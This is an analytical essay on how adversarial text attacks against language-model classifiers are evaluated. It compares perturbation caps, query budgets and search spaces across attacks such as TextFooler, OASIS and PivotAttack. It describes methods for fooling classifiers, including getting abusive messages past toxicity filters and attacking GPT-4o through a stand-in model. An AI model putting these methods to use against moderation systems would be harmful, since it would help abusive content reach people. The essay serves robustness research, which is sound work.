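Chen and colleagues noticed this effect when they removed parts of OASIS. On Yahoo, with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 as the victim, the full method flipped 56.5% of the labels and changed 4.4% of the words on average. A version that chose its attacks by success rate alone flipped 27.3% and changed 3.4%. The researchers explain that the weaker versions tend to succeed only on texts that need few changes. If the full method flipped all the texts that this version flipped, and also changed 3.4% of their words on average, then it changed about 5.3% of the words in the other texts it flipped.

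The effect can also influence which attacks OASIS chooses. It searches for combinations with a high success rate and a low average perturbation rate. A combination that flips only a few very easy texts can have a low enough perturbation rate to remain a candidate despite its low success rate. OASIS is less likely to choose it in the end, because the final choice is a compromise between the two measures.

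To deal with this problem, Guo and colleagues do not compare the text quality of any attack whose success rate is more than 20 percentage points below the others. On Yelp with 200 queries, this rule excludes TextFooler, which flips only 32.24% of the labels. Its texts have a perturbation rate of 7.67%, lower than LBA's 8.15%, but LBA flips three times as many labels. With 600 queries, TextFooler's success rate is 80.08%, 19.5 points below LBA's, so they include it.

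A 20-point cutoff is rather arbitrary, and a 19-point gap can still distort the averages. It would be fairer to compare two attacks only on the texts that both flip. Guo and colleagues' shared starting procedure should make this possible for the five hard-label attacks, because it should lead them all to succeed on the same texts.

### PivotAttack's cap rises with unused queries

Liang and colleagues define PivotAttack's rising cap as the smaller of a fixed maximum and the result of this formula:

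*10% + unused queries ÷ number of words in the text*

The search for important words leaves at least 20 of the 100 queries for replacing them. With 20 left, the formula gives 25% for a 133-word Yelp review but 121% for an 18-word MR sentence, so only the fixed maximum restricts the attack on the MR sentence. Liang and colleagues do not give that maximum, so readers cannot tell how strict it is on short texts.

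PivotAttack was also tested against WordLSTM with a fixed 10% cap on the amount of change. The table compares the results with those of the best competing attack on each dataset.

| | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack with the rising cap | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| PivotAttack with a fixed 10% cap | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| Best rival | 14.5% (TextHacker) | 48.3% (LimeAttack) |

With the fixed cap, PivotAttack loses its lead on both datasets, although the difference on Yelp is only about one text in 1,000. The paper doesn't state which cap the rivals had, so it's unclear whether the original comparison was fair. If the rivals had a fixed cap of 10%, as in Zhu and colleagues' LimeAttack experiments, PivotAttack owed its lead at least partly to a looser rule. If they also had the rising cap, a fixed cap would probably lower their success rates too, and PivotAttack might stay ahead.

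Some of the attacks may have had a fixed cap. Short SST-2 sentences were left out because of the limit on changes, but the rising cap would often have allowed changes to them.

Some of the rise in success rate on Yelp, from 14.4% to 16.8%, may have a cause other than the looser cap, such as random variation between runs. If the looser cap caused the whole rise, about one success in seven would be a text with more than 10% of its words changed. These texts alone would bring the average perturbation rate to at least 1.4%, even if the other successes needed no changes, yet the reported average is 1.4% with either cap. The MR figures are easier to reconcile with the looser cap, because the average perturbation rate there rises from 4.8% to 5.1%.

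The similarity scores don't help settle the matter on Yelp with BERT, where Liang and colleagues report 99.3% to 99.5% for all six attacks they compare. The attacks changed only 1.0% to 3.4% of the words, which may be too little to affect the vector of a long review much. LimeAttack has a lower similarity than TextHoaxer, 99.3% against 99.4%, although it changed fewer words. The scores separate the attacks much better in Guo and colleagues' experiment without a cap, where they range from 0.69 to 0.93 for the five hard-label attacks on Yelp with 200 queries.

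### Showing the success rate at every cap

Instead of choosing one cap, researchers can plot the success rate for a range of caps. Each point shows the share of all attacked texts that the attack flips within that limit. Because the failures stay in the denominator, an attack can't improve its curve by succeeding only on easy texts. The two attacks in the example above would have these success rates:

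| Perturbation cap | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 40% |
| 2% | 40% | 40% |
| 8% | 40% | 80% |

Attack B is at least as good at every cap, although its higher average perturbation rate made it look worse.

Chen and colleagues plot such curves for caps between 3% and 12%, using DistilBERT and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 as the victim models. On Yahoo, OASIS has the highest success rate at almost every cap for both models. On SST-2 the curves are closer together, so the choice of cap is more likely to affect which attack ranks first.

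These curves would make it easier to compare papers with different caps. If one paper used a 5% cap and another used 10%, a reader could look up both attacks at 5%, though the other rules would still have to match, especially the query budget. Researchers should also state whether they reran the attack for each cap or ran it once and discarded the flips that exceeded the cap. The two methods may give different curves, because an attack given the cap in advance can search for a text that satisfies it. The same kind of plot works for similarity floors, and Guo and colleagues plot both for their successful texts.

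### Do the changes have to be hard to notice?

Papers often justify limits on edits by saying that people should not notice the changes. Guo and colleagues, for instance, treat this as part of the definition of an adversarial text. Chen, Gao and colleagues (not the group behind OASIS) argue that real attackers often don't need their changes to go unnoticed. Someone posting an abusive message needs it to get past a filter and still be understood by readers, but odd spelling is acceptable.

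They therefore rank an attacker's goals, putting fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries ahead of small edits and fluent text. They also found that attacks with less noticeable edits can damage the meaning more. Human annotators scored altered toxic messages from 0 to 2 for how well they kept the original meaning. Their own method, which uses visible misspellings and added phrases, scored 1.98, while TextFooler, which replaces words with intended synonyms, scored 0.87.

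*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a survey in which 378 participants judged more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. The participants recognized 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered and identified 52.38% of the words that the attacks had changed. The paper concludes that such attacks would not work well in practice against systems whose texts people read, because a suspicious reader could spot them.

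Automatic checks could also catch some altered texts. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out that a grammar checker can easily detect texts with grammatical errors. This defense would be weak on a forum where many ordinary users make mistakes, but it could work better for edited news articles.

Much of the disagreement is about what the attacker wants. Chen, Gao and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Morris and colleagues give two more examples. Someone altering a plagiarized essay to fool a plagiarism checker needs it to stay grammatical, while people who download an illegally shared document may not care about the alterations.

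The argument about real attackers is weaker for datasets such as Yelp and SNLI, where researchers mostly want to know whether a classifier handles small changes in wording. Chen, Gao and colleagues limit their proposal to security and accept that careful synonym substitutions are useful for testing robustness. Even if readers can spot the changes, a cap on the amount of change still helps these tests because it makes attacks easier to compare and reduces the risk that the original label no longer fits the text.

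## How should a query limit be set and counted?

Researchers limit the number of queries because each one has a drawback for the attacker. Guo and colleagues mention that queries cost money and that a stream of nearly identical texts can expose the attacker. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, likewise expect monitoring systems to notice attacks that make too many calls. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, use the number of queries as a rough measure of running time, which matters when someone needs thousands of altered texts to train a classifier.

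A query count measures some of these costs better than others. If a service charges by the word, a query with a 151-word Yahoo text costs about eight times as much as one with an 18-word MR sentence.

### How the number of queries grows

Suppose a text has *W* words and each word has *T* possible substitutes. An attack that ranks words first, as TextFooler does, deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, which takes *W* queries. It then tries the substitutes for one word at a time, starting with the most important word, which takes up to *W* × *T* queries. The maximum number of queries doubles if the text is twice as long.

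Greedy search skips the ranking. In each round it tries every substitute at every position and keeps the best single change. A round takes up to *W* × *T* queries and there can be up to *W* rounds, so a text twice as long can take four times as many queries. Beam search works the same way but keeps several versions after each round. Keeping eight versions takes about eight times as many queries.

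Population methods keep a set of altered texts and improve it over many iterations. Yoo and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization, which combines each text with the best versions found so far. Both used 60 texts and up to 20 iterations. The number of queries grows with both of these settings, and for particle swarm it also grows with the length of the text.

Yoo and colleagues then measured how many queries each method used with no query limit, giving every method the same substitutes and constraints. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack on BERT, with substitutes from counter-fitted GloVe word vectors. All the attacks are soft-label.

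| Search method | Maximum grows with | SNLI | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | *W* × *T* | 22 | 28 | 187 |
| Greedy | *W*² × *T* | 7 | 35 | 810 |
| Beam, 8 versions | 8 × *W*² × *T* | 18 | 175 | 5,546 |
| Genetic algorithm | population × iterations × *T* | 78 | 516 | 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | population × iterations × *W* × *T* | 1,248 | 2,413 | 20,279 |

On Yelp, particle swarm needs over 100 times as many queries as word ranking. A limit of 1,000 would be more than a typical ranking attack needs but less than a fifth of what beam search usually uses. On SNLI, greedy search uses fewer queries than ranking, because ranking uses a query on every word before it changes anything.

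An average query count means little without the success rate. Lv and colleagues compare BufferSearch with a random search on IMDB. The random search averages only 125 queries per text, compared with 502 for BufferSearch, but BERT still classifies 62.8% of the texts correctly after the random search and only 11.7% after BufferSearch. The attacks' success rates would be easier to compare if both had the same query limit.

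### The same limit for short and long texts

Liang and colleagues allow 100 queries per text on every dataset, which is about 5.6 queries per word on MR, 1.3 on Amazon, 0.8 on Yelp and 0.7 on Yahoo. Chen and colleagues allow 1,000, or 7.5 per word on Yelp, which is closer to Liang and colleagues' 5.6 on MR than to their 0.8 on Yelp.

An attack with fewer queries than words can't test every word. TextFooler would need 133 queries just to rank the words of an average Yelp review. LimeAttack's published procedure also uses one query per word for ranking, yet Liang and colleagues report that LimeAttack had a success rate of 8.0% against DistilBERT on Yelp. Its successes may come from shorter reviews or from a version that ranks with fewer queries. Some are probably among the 3.7% of reviews that DistilBERT misclassified before the attack.

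A limit that rises with text length would be less uneven. Guo and colleagues use three query budgets per dataset, one below, one near and one above TextFooler's average number of queries.

| Dataset | Average words | TextFooler's average queries | Budgets | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 110 | 50, 100, 150 | 2.5, 5.0, 7.5 |
| AG News | 43 | 255 | 100, 200, 300 | 2.3, 4.7, 7.0 |
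| Yelp | 152 | 406 | 200, 400, 600 | 1.3, 2.6, 3.9 |
| IMDB | 215 | 733 | 400, 700, 1,000 | 1.9, 3.3, 4.7 |

These budgets still give short texts more queries per word, but the gap between MR and Yelp is about twofold instead of sevenfold.

This method's weakness is that TextFooler's average query count isn't fixed for a given dataset. On Yelp, Lv and colleagues measured 384 queries against WordCNN, 430 against WordLSTM and 502 against BERT. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) reports 810 against BERT, with somewhat different constraints. Budgets based on that figure would be twice as large as Guo and colleagues' budgets.

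Calibrating the limit on one attack also favors attacks whose query counts grow with text length in the same way. TextFooler's query count rises in proportion to text length, so a limit tied to it leaves greedy and beam search increasingly short of queries on long texts. TextFooler also sees confidence scores, so the number of queries it needs is a questionable guide to how many a hard-label attack needs.

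A simpler rule would be to allow a fixed number of queries per word. Five per word would give 90 queries for an average MR sentence and 665 for an average Yelp review. Anyone could apply this rule without first running TextFooler, although it would also suit ranking attacks better than greedy ones. Any single budget favors some search methods over others, which is a good reason to test several budgets.

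### Rankings that change with the budget

Yoo and colleagues plotted success rates for limits of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranking attacks do well within a few queries, but greedy and beam search overtake them with more queries, and the population methods do worse. On SNLI, however, ranking isn't worth the queries it uses, and other methods use theirs more efficiently.

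The best way to order words for replacement depends on the query budget. Random order beats ranking by deletion at the very smallest budgets, because producing a random order uses no queries, but ranking by deletion is better at all larger budgets.

In Guo and colleagues' results, the ranking of two published soft-label attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, clearly reverses when the query budget changes but the texts and the victim model, BERT, stay the same. TextBugger changes characters as well as words. The table gives success rates in percent.

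| Dataset and attack | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, TextBugger | 32.6 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| MR, TextFooler | 13.7 | 51.9 | 73.2 |
| Yelp, TextBugger | 38.4 | 63.2 | 76.4 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 32.2 | 63.0 | 80.1 |

On MR, a comparison at only one query budget could favor either attack, depending on the budget. TextBugger appears more than twice as effective as TextFooler at 50 queries, but TextFooler leads by 10 points at 150. On AG News and IMDB, TextBugger leads at all three budgets, though its lead shrinks to about one point.

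For outside-in attacks, the query limit can change which attack produces better text. On MR with 50 queries, TextHoaxer changes 21.6% of the words and HQA-Attack changes 25.2%. With 150 queries, HQA-Attack changes fewer words than TextHoaxer, 14.4% against 15.8%. Their success rates are equal at each limit because they share a starting procedure.

A generous limit can also hide a large difference in efficiency. Maheshwary and colleagues, who developed the hard-label attack described earlier, also published a soft-label attack in 2021. It saves queries by using hashing to group similar altered versions of a text and sending the victim only one version from each group. With no limit, its success rate is within about two points of its rivals'. Maheshwary and colleagues also attacked 500 texts with budgets of up to 2,500 queries, using the same substitutes for every method. At 1,000 queries,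 the hashing attack flipped at least 200 more IMDB texts and at least 100 more Yelp texts than the best rival.

Lv and colleagues found the same pattern with limits of 30 to 750 queries on MR and 100 to 2,500 on Yelp and IMDB. At the lowest limits, BufferSearch changed the classifier's prediction on several times as many texts as the other attacks did, but the attacks were nearly equal at the highest limits.

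### LimeAttack and TextHoaxer at 100 and 1,000 queries

PivotAttack's experiments used 100 queries and OASIS's used 1,000, and both included LimeAttack and TextHoaxer. The table gives the success rates on Yelp, in percent, for the five victim models in both papers.

| Victim | LimeAttack, 100 | TextHoaxer, 100 | LimeAttack, 1,000 | TextHoaxer, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 11.1 | 9.8 | 31.4 | 74.4 |
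| WordLSTM | 11.9 | 9.5 | 29.1 | 79.1 |
| DistilBERT | 8.0 | 7.0 | 19.0 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.7 | 3.2 | 16.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 13.5 | 12.5 | 38.3 | 9.5 |

LimeAttack does slightly better than TextHoaxer against all five victim models at 100 queries, but much worse against four of them at 1,000. This fits TextHoaxer's approach, which starts with a heavily changed review and then repairs it. After 100 queries, the repaired review may still exceed a cap on changed words, but after 1,000 it often doesn't.

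The papers differ in more than their query budgets. Chen and colleagues limit edits more strictly and leave out texts that the victim model misclassified before the attack, while Liang and colleagues seem to count those texts as successes. PivotAttack's cap also depends on the number of unused queries, so it can only tighten as the attack uses them. The reviews and the trained classifiers may differ too.

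Removing the earlier mistakes lowers the DistilBERT figures at 100 queries to about 4.5% for LimeAttack and 3.4% for TextHoaxer, which keeps their order. Chen and colleagues' stricter limits on edits should hurt TextHoaxer more than LimeAttack, so they are unlikely to explain why TextHoaxer pulls ahead. The larger query budget is the most plausible cause. But LimeAttack's lead at 100 queries is only about 10 reviews in 1,000, so it is safer to say that the two attacks are close at 100 queries and far apart at 1,000 queries.

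This explanation doesn't fit the results for zero-shot Qwen2.5, where LimeAttack leads at both budgets. TextHoaxer's rate appears to fall as the budget rises, but only before the correction for earlier mistakes, which lowers 12.5% to about 1.7%. It is unclear why TextHoaxer does so much worse against this victim than against the other four.

Both papers also varied the budget. Liang and colleagues tried 50 to 500 queries and found PivotAttack ahead throughout, but they tested only MR and SST-2, their shortest sentiment datasets. Five hundred queries is about 28 per word on MR, and matching that rate on Yelp would take about 3,700, so the test doesn't establish that PivotAttack would keep its lead on long reviews with a larger budget. Chen and colleagues tried 100 to 900 queries on SST-2 and Yahoo, against fine-tuned Qwen2.5. OASIS led at every budget, and its lead became clearer as the later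 attacks in its sequence had more queries to use.

Producing such a curve doesn't always take many runs. If an attack behaves the same way whatever its budget, researchers can run it once with a large budget and record when it first finds an acceptable flip. Otherwise, they have to rerun it at each budget. PivotAttack needs these reruns because its cap and its search for important words both depend on the budget.

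### Which queries and preparations count?

Guo and colleagues count the queries used to create an outside-in attack's starting text, which is important to do when budgets are small. On MR, five hard-label attacks flip BERT's label for about 91% of the texts within 50 queries, and they can use only the remaining queries to improve the text. If a paper left out the starting queries, these attacks could make their first flip without using any of the budget and then use all of it to improve the text.

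Other costs fall outside a per-text count because the attacker pays them beforehand or on a different model. When preparation involves queries to the victim, spreading them over the attacked texts gives a fairer figure:

*queries per text = queries during the attack + (queries beforehand ÷ number of texts attacked)*

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that use one or five queries per text. The attacker first has the victim model label 50 texts and trains a stand-in model on the results, then searches for edits that fool the stand-in and sends the best candidates to the victim. On a dataset of tweets labeled by emotion, one query per text flips an average of 45.5% of the labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Five queries flip 69.4%, since the attack succeeds if any of the five candidates works.

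If an attacker used this method on 1,000 texts, the 50 earlier queries would raise the average from 1 query per text to 1.05. With only 50 texts, the average would be 2. Both averages are far below 100, so the attack still uses very few queries. Wang and colleagues also need the victim's label for the original text to determine whether the label changed. This adds one query per text, which is negligible in a budget of 1,000 but doubles a budget of one.

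*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) uses zero queries. It trains a stand-in model on about 200,000 texts from a different dataset for the same task as the victim. The attack keeps the first half of a text and uses GPT-2 to write a new continuation, which is a much larger change than swapping a few words. It fools the victim on 54.6% of the texts in one dataset of sensitive information but 0.7% in one of the spam datasets.

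Na and colleagues gave the rival attacks up to 10 queries per text. TextFooler scored 0% on seven of the eight datasets and 0.2% on the other. It uses one query per word before making its first replacement, so it can't start editing a text of more than 10 words. Its near-zero scores mostly reflect the limit and would be a poor basis for ranking it against attacks with larger query limits.

Attackers can do some preparation without querying the victim model. The hashing attack of Maheshwary and colleagues ranks words partly with a separate model, trained on Yelp to attack IMDB classifiers and on IMDB to attack Yelp classifiers. Without that model, the attack needs an average of 475 queries on Yelp instead of 366. The separate model helps an attacker who worries about being detected, but it requires more data and computing.

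LBA also replaces queries with local computation, because it scores each candidate's quality before deciding whether to query the victim model. Query counts are therefore a poor measure of running time for such attacks, so papers should report running time as well.

OASIS uses extra queries to choose which three attacks to run and in what order. With seven attacks available, there are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible sequences. Chen and colleagues test sequences on 100 MR texts with a local BERT, allowing 1,000 queries per text, so one sequence can take up to 100,000 queries and all 210 could take up to 21 million. They call testing every sequence impractical, so they use a genetic search. But the search keeps 30 sequences and runs for 10 generations, so if each generation produces 30 more, it could test over 300 sequences, including repeats.

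Chen and colleagues do this search once and reuse the chosen sequence against every victim. Leaving the search out of the budget is reasonable if the budget is meant to measure how exposed the attack is to the victim's operator, who never sees those queries. It is less reasonable if the budget is meant to compare the effort attacks require, since a rival attack might also improve if tuned on the same MR texts.

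BufferSearch raises a different problem because it learns from one text to the next. It records how much each substitute lowered the victim model's confidence on earlier texts and skips substitutes that seem unlikely to help. The number of queries it needs for a text therefore depends on how many texts it has already attacked. Lv and colleagues include the queries used on those earlier texts in their main averages.

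In a separate test, they built the records using 1,000 to 10,000 other texts before attacking the usual 1,000. The larger records helped only slightly. BufferSearch averages about 314 queries per Yelp review against WordLSTM, so attacking 10,000 extra reviews would take about 3.1 million queries, or 3,100 for each of the 1,000 reviews in the final test. A limit that covered only the final test would miss nearly all of the queries used.

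### More queries should not lower the success rate

An attack allowed 300 queries could stop after 100 and return what it had found by then. If the victim, texts and other rules stay the same, its success rate should therefore not fall as the budget rises, apart from random variation between runs. Guo and colleagues' results against BERT are consistent with this for every attack on all four datasets.

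The check raises a question about PivotAttack, which succeeded slightly less often with 300 queries than with 100. Liang and colleagues removed parts of the attack in two experiments to see how much each part contributed. In the first, the complete attack had 100 queries against WordLSTM and succeeded on 16.8% of the Yelp texts and 50.6% of the MR texts. In the second, it had 300 queries and succeeded on 15.2% and 49.8%.

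The paper doesn't name the victim model in the second experiment. If it was WordLSTM again, the success rates fell when they should have risen, especially since extra queries also loosen PivotAttack's cap. WordCNN wouldn't fit either, because PivotAttack already reached 51.5% on MR against it with 100 queries. BERT would fit, since the rates against BERT were 9.7% and 47.5% with 100 queries. The apparent fall may therefore just be due to an unreported change of victim.

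## Were the attacks choosing from the same set of changes?

Two attacks with the same query limit and perturbation cap can still have different words to choose from. A higher success rate is therefore good evidence of a better search method only if both attacks search the same space.

### How large is a search space?

Yoo and colleagues write the search space of a text *x* as a formula:

*S(x) = {T(x) : every constraint accepts the pair x, T(x)}*

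Here *T(x)* is one version that the attack's transformation can produce. To count the versions before any constraints apply, suppose the text has *W* words and each has *T* substitutes (now a number). Each position has *T* + 1 options, because the attack can also keep the original word. One of the resulting combinations is the unedited text, so:

*number of edited versions = (T + 1)^W − 1*

Some words have more substitutes than others. If "highly" has two, "watchable" has one and "stuff" has none, the phrase "Highly watchable stuff" has 3 × 2 × 1 − 1 = 5 edited versions.

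Small changes to *T* can greatly change the number of possible edited versions of a longer text. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, compare a genetic attack that considered 8 candidates per word with an "improved" successor that considered 50. For an 18-word sentence, this raises the number of edited versions from about 10¹⁷ to about 5 × 10³⁰. The successor also had a better search method, so its higher success rate could come from either change.

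Constraints can shrink the search space just as much. With 50 substitutes per word, a 20-word text has about 10³⁴ edited versions. Capping changes at 10% of the words allows at most two substitutions, which leaves 476,000 versions, made up of 20 × 50 with one substitution and 190 × 50² with two.

The search space also limits how well any search method can do. If none of the allowed versions of a text fools the victim model, every attack on that text will fail. The success rate is therefore the product of two shares:

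*success rate = share of texts with a flip in the search space × share of those texts where the search finds one*

The first share depends on the substitutes, the constraints and the victim. Only the second depends on the search method.

### Where the substitutes come from

Attacks that use counter-fitted word vectors take the nearest neighbors of the original word as candidate replacements. Every word has a long list of neighbors, so researchers must decide how many to use and how close each must be. WordNet, a database of English words and their relationships, lists synonyms directly and often has only a few for a word.

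HowNet describes words by sememes, the smallest units of meaning. According to *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), HowNet labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, treating each sense of a word separately. An attack can replace a word with another that has matching labels, although the two aren't always synonyms.

Masked language models, such as BERT, predict a missing word from the words around it. Their suggestions tend to fit the sentence but can change its meaning. For example, "good" and "terrible" both fit in "The food was ___".

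Attacks then filter these candidates in different ways. The table gives the original settings of six attacks, as Zhan and colleagues list them. BAE and BERT-Attack replace words with BERT's predictions. PWWS ranks words by importance and replaces them with WordNet synonyms.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Candidates per word | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | BERT | 50 | Sentence: 0.8 |
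| BERT-Attack | BERT | 48 | Sentence: 0.2 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 50 | Sentence: 0.5; word: 0.5 |
| Genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | 8 | Word: 0.5 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | All available | None |
| PWWS | WordNet | All available | None |

BAE and BERT-Attack have almost the same candidates, but BAE's similarity floor is much stricter.

Even a published threshold can be ambiguous. Morris and colleagues give the genetic attack's word-similarity threshold as 0.75, while Zhan and colleagues give 0.5. These could be the same rule on different scales, since a squared distance of 0.5 between two vectors of length 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75. If someone used 0.5 as the minimum cosine similarity, the attack would be less constrained than the original.

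### The same search method in three spaces

Yoo and colleagues tested search methods in three search spaces, with no query limit. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 MR sentences, and BERT on 1,000 SNLI pairs.

The first space took substitutes from counter-fitted GloVe vectors, the second from HowNet and the third from WordNet. In all three, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the attack couldn't change common words such as "the" or change any word twice. The GloVe and HowNet spaces required a sentence similarity of at least 0.9 by BERTScore, which compares the words of two sentences using BERT's vectors. The WordNet space had the same minimum but measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The GloVe space also required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement.

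Yoo and colleagues also had to add a constraint check to two of the search methods, genetic and particle swarm. The original versions combine altered texts without checking whether the result satisfies the constraints, so they can leave the search space.

The table gives success rates against BERT, in percent.

| Search method | MR, GloVe | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet | Yelp, GloVe | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet |
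|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 33.7 | 91.9 | 54.3 |
| PWWS ranking | 21.0 | 73.6 | 58.2 | 35.3 | 95.1 | 58.2 |
| Greedy | 20.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 39.5 | 93.2 | 63.2 |
| Beam, 8 versions | 21.8 | 81.2 | 65.8 | 42.7 | 95.6 | 67.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 37.6 | 89.3 | 62.1 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8 | 82.4 | 65.4 | 47.2 | 96.6 | 74.9 |

On MR, greedy search succeeds 20.6% of the time with the GloVe space and 78.6% of the time with the HowNet space. Within the GloVe space, the success rate ranges only from 17.0% to 21.8% across search methods.

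That comparison understates how much the search method matters. On Yelp, the success rate in the GloVe space ranges from 29.9%, when the attack replaces words in random order, to 47.2% with particle swarm. On MR, success rates in the HowNet space span almost 29 points across the methods in the table.

On MR in the GloVe space, beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm each flip 109 of the 500 texts (21.8%). The three methods work quite differently, so the tie probably means that they have found nearly all the texts an attack can flip in this space. This helps explain why the search method matters so little here. Ranking by deletion flips 17.0%, or 78% as many as each of the other three.

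In the HowNet space, the best method flips 82.4% of the MR texts, and ranking by deletion flips 65% as many. Many more texts can be flipped in the larger space, but ranking misses a larger share of them.

The choice of space can change which search method performs better. On Yelp, greedy search beats PWWS ranking by 4.2 points in the GloVe space but loses by 1.9 points in the HowNet space.

The GloVe space's extra limit on word similarity is a likely reason that counter-fitted vectors did poorly here, so these results don't show that HowNet is a more effective source of substitutes. Removing an equally strict limit greatly raised the success rate of Morris and colleagues' version of TextFooler. When Zhan and colleagues compared sources, counter-fitted vectors gave higher success rates than HowNet or WordNet.

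### TextFooler against the genetic attack

Yoo and colleagues complain that many papers introduce a new search method and change the search space at the same time. One of their examples is the TextFooler paper, which compared TextFooler with the genetic attack. TextFooler filtered altered texts by sentence similarity, while the genetic attack used a language model to filter out improbable wording. This difference could explain TextFooler's higher success rate.

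They describe another paper's comparison as worse. That paper reported that a sampling method beat the genetic attack, but the sampling method had no constraints to preserve the text's meaning.

Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's search method with the genetic search method on 1,000 MR texts, with BERT as the victim model. They ran both methods with TextFooler's original limits and with the stricter limits they had developed.

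| Limits on edits | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter limits | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The genetic search does slightly better under both sets of limits, although it uses more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's reported advantage therefore came from its looser limits.

The size of the genetic search's lead is less certain. In the paper's main results, TextFooler has a success rate of 86.6% on MR with its original limits, 4.5 points below its rate in this comparison. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than the 3.9 points between the two search methods. The effect of the limits is much clearer, since tightening them lowers both methods' success rates by more than 80 points.

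### Changing one setting at a time

Zhan and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed one part of the search space at a time. They attacked BERT on MR and SST-2 using word ranking and greedy search, and on AG News using only word ranking because greedy search took too long. Each result comes from two runs of 500 texts.

The experiments used six sources of substitutes: three masked language models, counter-fitted vectors, WordNet and HowNet. They also varied the number of candidates per word from 10 to 80. In one example on AG News, going from 10 to 50 candidates raised the success rate by 19% and reduced the amount of changed text by 15%, but increased the number of queries by 121%. More candidates made little difference with WordNet or HowNet, probably because they have few substitutes for most words.

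The similarity limits lowered the success rate, as expected. At the same minimum score, the Universal Sentence Encoder lowered it more than BERTScore did, so "a sentence similarity of at least 0.9" is incomplete without the name of the measure.

Some constraints made the text worse in ways they were supposed to prevent. Requiring a substitute to be the same part of speech lowered perplexity, but it also increased the number of grammatical errors and usually the number of changed words. This may be because the attack had fewer effective substitutes to choose from and had to change more words, with each change risking another error. The limit on word similarity also increased grammatical errors.

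Protecting common words from changes worked better. It generally lowered the success rate, but in most cases it reduced perplexity, grammatical errors and the number of changed words.

### Two standard search spaces

Zhan and colleagues used these results to design two search spaces for other researchers to use. SSIP (Search Space for ImPerceptibility) is meant for attacks whose edits should be hard to notice. SSET (Search Space for EffecTiveness) is meant for producing many altered texts, for example to train a classifier or test its robustness.

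| Setting | SSIP | SSET |
|---|---|---|
| Source of substitutes | HowNet | RoBERTa, a masked language model |
| Candidates per word | 20 | 20 |
| Sentence similarity | BERTScore of at least 0.95 | No limit |
| Word similarity | No limit | No limit |
| Part of speech | No check | No check |
| Common words | Protected, using the list in the NLTK software library | Not protected |

They then ran eight attacks against BERT on AG News and MR. Each attack kept its search method and ran in its original space, in SSIP and in SSET. The table gives the success rates on AG News, in percent.

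| Attack | Type of search | Original space | SSIP | SSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | Population | 56.8 | 25.6 | 94.0 |
| TextBugger | Ranking | 54.4 | 10.8 | 87.3 |
| TextFooler | Ranking | 50.6 | 8.3 | 85.2 |
| PWWS | Ranking | 46.5 | 20.8 | 82.1 |
| Improved genetic | Population | 33.0 | 21.1 | 50.2 |
| Genetic | Population | 26.0 | 14.8 | 37.2 |
| BAE | Ranking | 17.9 | 9.7 | 81.6 |
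| Faster genetic | Population | 16.5 | 20.9 | 41.8 |

In their original spaces, TextFooler beats BAE by almost 33 points. In SSET its lead is less than four points, and in SSIP it trails by more than one point. TextAttack's documentation lists the same greedy, ranking-based search for both attacks, so nearly all of TextFooler's original lead seems to come from its search space. BAE required a sentence similarity of 0.8 and TextFooler only 0.5, and the two attacks also drew their substitutes from different sources.

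The results on MR are similar. TextFooler leads BAE by 71.8% to 61.3% in their original spaces, but BAE is slightly ahead in SSIP (29.8% to 28.7%) and SSET (96.6% to 96.4%).

Even when the attacks share a search space, their ranking depends on which space it is. TextFooler ranks third of the eight attacks on AG News in SSET and last in SSIP, while particle swarm ranks first in both. It makes sense to test a new search method in at least two spaces, because a good result in one may not carry over to another.

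SSIP lowers the success rate of most attacks but raises that of the faster genetic attack from 16.5% to 20.9%, so it is also too simple to call one space strict and another loose. The original version of that attack considers only eight neighbors per word, and HowNet may include useful substitutes that aren't among them.

### How fair was the re-run?

To save time, Zhan and colleagues re-ran the genetic and particle swarm attacks with a population of 10 texts and 10 iterations, instead of the original 60 texts and 20 iterations. This probably hurt the genetic attacks most in SSET, where they score far below the ranking attacks. It also weakens the paper's argument that the search space matters much more than the search method. In SSET, the eight attacks' success rates on AG News span 57 points, but those of the four ranking attacks, which kept their original settings, are within six points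 of each other.

TextBugger, which normally changes characters as well as words, may also have had more edits available than the other attacks. On AG News in SSET, its texts averaged three more grammatical errors than the originals, while the averages for the other seven attacks changed by less than 0.15. This suggests that TextBugger still misspelled words, which the other attacks couldn't do.

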